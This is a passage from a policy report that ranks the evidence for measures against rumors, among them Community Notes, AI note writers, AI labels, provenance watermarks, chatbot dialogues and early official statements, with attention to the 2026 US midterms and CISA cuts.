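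AI has changed how people write notes more than how they approve them. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of helpful notes per day has since risen 86 percent, and that one AI writer produced 52 percent of helpful notes in June 2026. They work on Community Notes for X's owner and did not measure how many reposts the extra notes prevented. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X and found that people rated its notes more helpful than human notes on the same posts. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so they are now the bottleneck.

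Community Notes also depend on officials, because a note needs a source and there may be none in the first hour after an attack. An early police statement gives note writers something to cite, which may be its main benefit to people who don't follow the police online.

### Labels and provenance marks

An AI label identifies a picture as made by software. A provenance mark, such as the invisible watermark in the Paris image, records where a file came from so a platform can label it automatically. Rumor theory offers little guidance on either. A label weakens one piece of evidence for a story but leaves the underlying question open, as in Paris.

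Labels change belief, though not always in the right direction. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed Americans and Britons headlines labeled as AI-generated. People thought the labeled headlines were less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checking warning, people judged the false headlines without one to be more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings.

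Provenance marks have the same weakness. If most honest pictures carried a mark, people might come to distrust a real photo from an old phone. If few do, people can't conclude anything from a missing mark. Users can also lose or remove the mark, as they did in Paris when they reposted the image. Software that guesses whether an image is AI-made can't make up for missing marks for long, because such detectors get worse as image generators improve, as Chrysidis and colleagues found.

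Marks that record when and where a camera took a picture might be more useful than marks that identify AI-generated content. Most of the misleading images and videos in the CONVEX data are miscaptioned, and a reliable date would expose many of them. But old footage has no such marks, so the benefit would come slowly.

### Talking to an AI

Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 22 percent, and the effect lasted. The chatbot asked why people believed the theory and answered their particular reasons with facts. When the researchers told it to persuade people without using evidence, the effect disappeared.

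Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot fakes on their own. Over a month, 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and then judged new pairs alone. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent on average with the chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they got worse at recognizing fakes. The researchers suspect that people had begun to rely on the chatbot.

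The sample is small, and fatigue could explain some of the decline. The measured benefit may also be too large, because the researchers removed the six of their 55 news items that the chatbot had misjudged. People using it in ordinary life would also see its mistakes.

A dialogue also needs facts. It can work against a long-running story, such as the claim that Paul McCartney died in 1966, because there is plenty of evidence against the claim. It works poorly in the first hours after an attack, when chatbots search the same unreliable posts as everyone else. So dialogue is weakest while officials are silent, which is when the theory predicts the most rumor.

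### What speaking early can cost

Courts limit what police can say. In the Southport case, prosecutors feared that publishing the suspect's religion could endanger the trial. If a murder trial collapsed because of a police statement, the victims' families would suffer most, and many people would probably take the collapse as proof that the authorities were hiding something. One compromise is to release facts that a jury will hear anyway, such as the suspect's age and birthplace, and hold back evidence, motive and any criminal record. Religion is difficult because it can bear on motive.

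An early statement can also be wrong. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, state officials said that a school police officer had confronted the gunman outside. They withdrew the claim two days later. WestJet took a similar risk when it published information that was only "almost confirmed", which turned out to be true. If the plane had been hijacked, few people would have believed the airline's next statement. In the earlier trust model, if trust in a police force fell from 90 to 50 percent, the rumor remaining after a statement would rise from 0.15 to 0.41, so one serious mistake could undo the benefit of many quick and accurate updates.

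Officials can reduce this risk by separating what they have confirmed from what they are still checking. But an accurate statement can still be too vague, as the first police wording in Southport was. Officials writing short messages in a hurry will sometimes be this vague, and the only remedy is to correct the message quickly.

### Who could act

Public bodies control most of the measures that reduce ambiguity. Police forces can prepare statements, and state legislatures can let officials process ballots early. Platforms control how quickly notes appear and whether labels remain on reposts, and AI companies control watermarks. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that senior Democratic lawmakers wrote to social media companies and AI developers in October 2026, asking them to strengthen safeguards against false voting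 information. The letter came two weeks before the vote, leaving little time for changes.

A county clerk can explain how ballots are counted locally but usually can't tell whether a foreign operation made a video about the count. To find out, American election officials have relied on the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran a website called Rumor Control during the 2020 election. By 2026 much of this support was gone. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government had cut thousands of workers whose jobs included election security. In July, Read told Johnson that CISA and similar agencies had largely gone quiet. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, described a "loose and often informal network" that states had put together to share information.

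Read and Fontes are Democrats, and Fontes was running for reelection, so both had political reasons to criticize the administration. But other evidence supports their criticism. Two days before the midterms, CNN reported, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). Some federal help had returned by September, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that it came too late for some officials. Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day. The president's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed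 to protect U.S. elections*.

Conflict between officials may matter as much as silence. Allport and Postman listed conflicting reports as a source of ambiguity, and voters receive such reports when the federal government suspects something their state denies. In July, for example, the Justice Department warned all 50 states that it would prosecute election officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on the voter rolls. It is too early to know whether weaker coordination led to more rumors in the midterms, since campaigners would have promoted claims about noncitizens anyway.

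### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these measures by the strength of the evidence that they work as intended, not by the size of their effects. The measures that the rumor law supports most directly are mostly near the bottom, largely because nobody has run the trials. Some are still worth adopting. Promising to speak again at eight o'clock takes almost no effort, so an agency doesn't need much evidence to try it, but a law on counting ballots or a new rule for publishing notes is worth testing properly.

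| Rank | Measure | What it mainly changes | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Community Notes | Belief and reposting | A randomized pilot and large studies of real posts | Most notes arrive late or never |
| 2 | AI dialogues | Belief | Experiments with lasting effects | Need settled facts, and may weaken people's own judgment |
| 3 | Prebunking | Belief and critical ability | Randomized surveys and a trial on YouTube | Small effects, with little evidence on sharing |
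| 4 | Trusted messengers | Trust | Survey experiments in two countries | The right people may not want to speak |
| 5 | AI labels | Belief | Survey experiments | Also reduce belief in true content |
| 6 | Faster vote counts | Ambiguity | A comparison of US states | Some slow states also had close races |
| 7 | Quick official denials | Ambiguity | Two rumors on Twitter | Both cases were successes |
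| 8 | Rumor clinics | Belief | A wartime survey of readers | Can introduce people to the rumor |
| 9 | Advice people can act on | Anxiety | Small experiments that raised anxiety | None tested advice |
| 10 | Fixed update times, admitting what is unknown, and hotlines | Ambiguity | Theory and officials' impressions | No controlled test |
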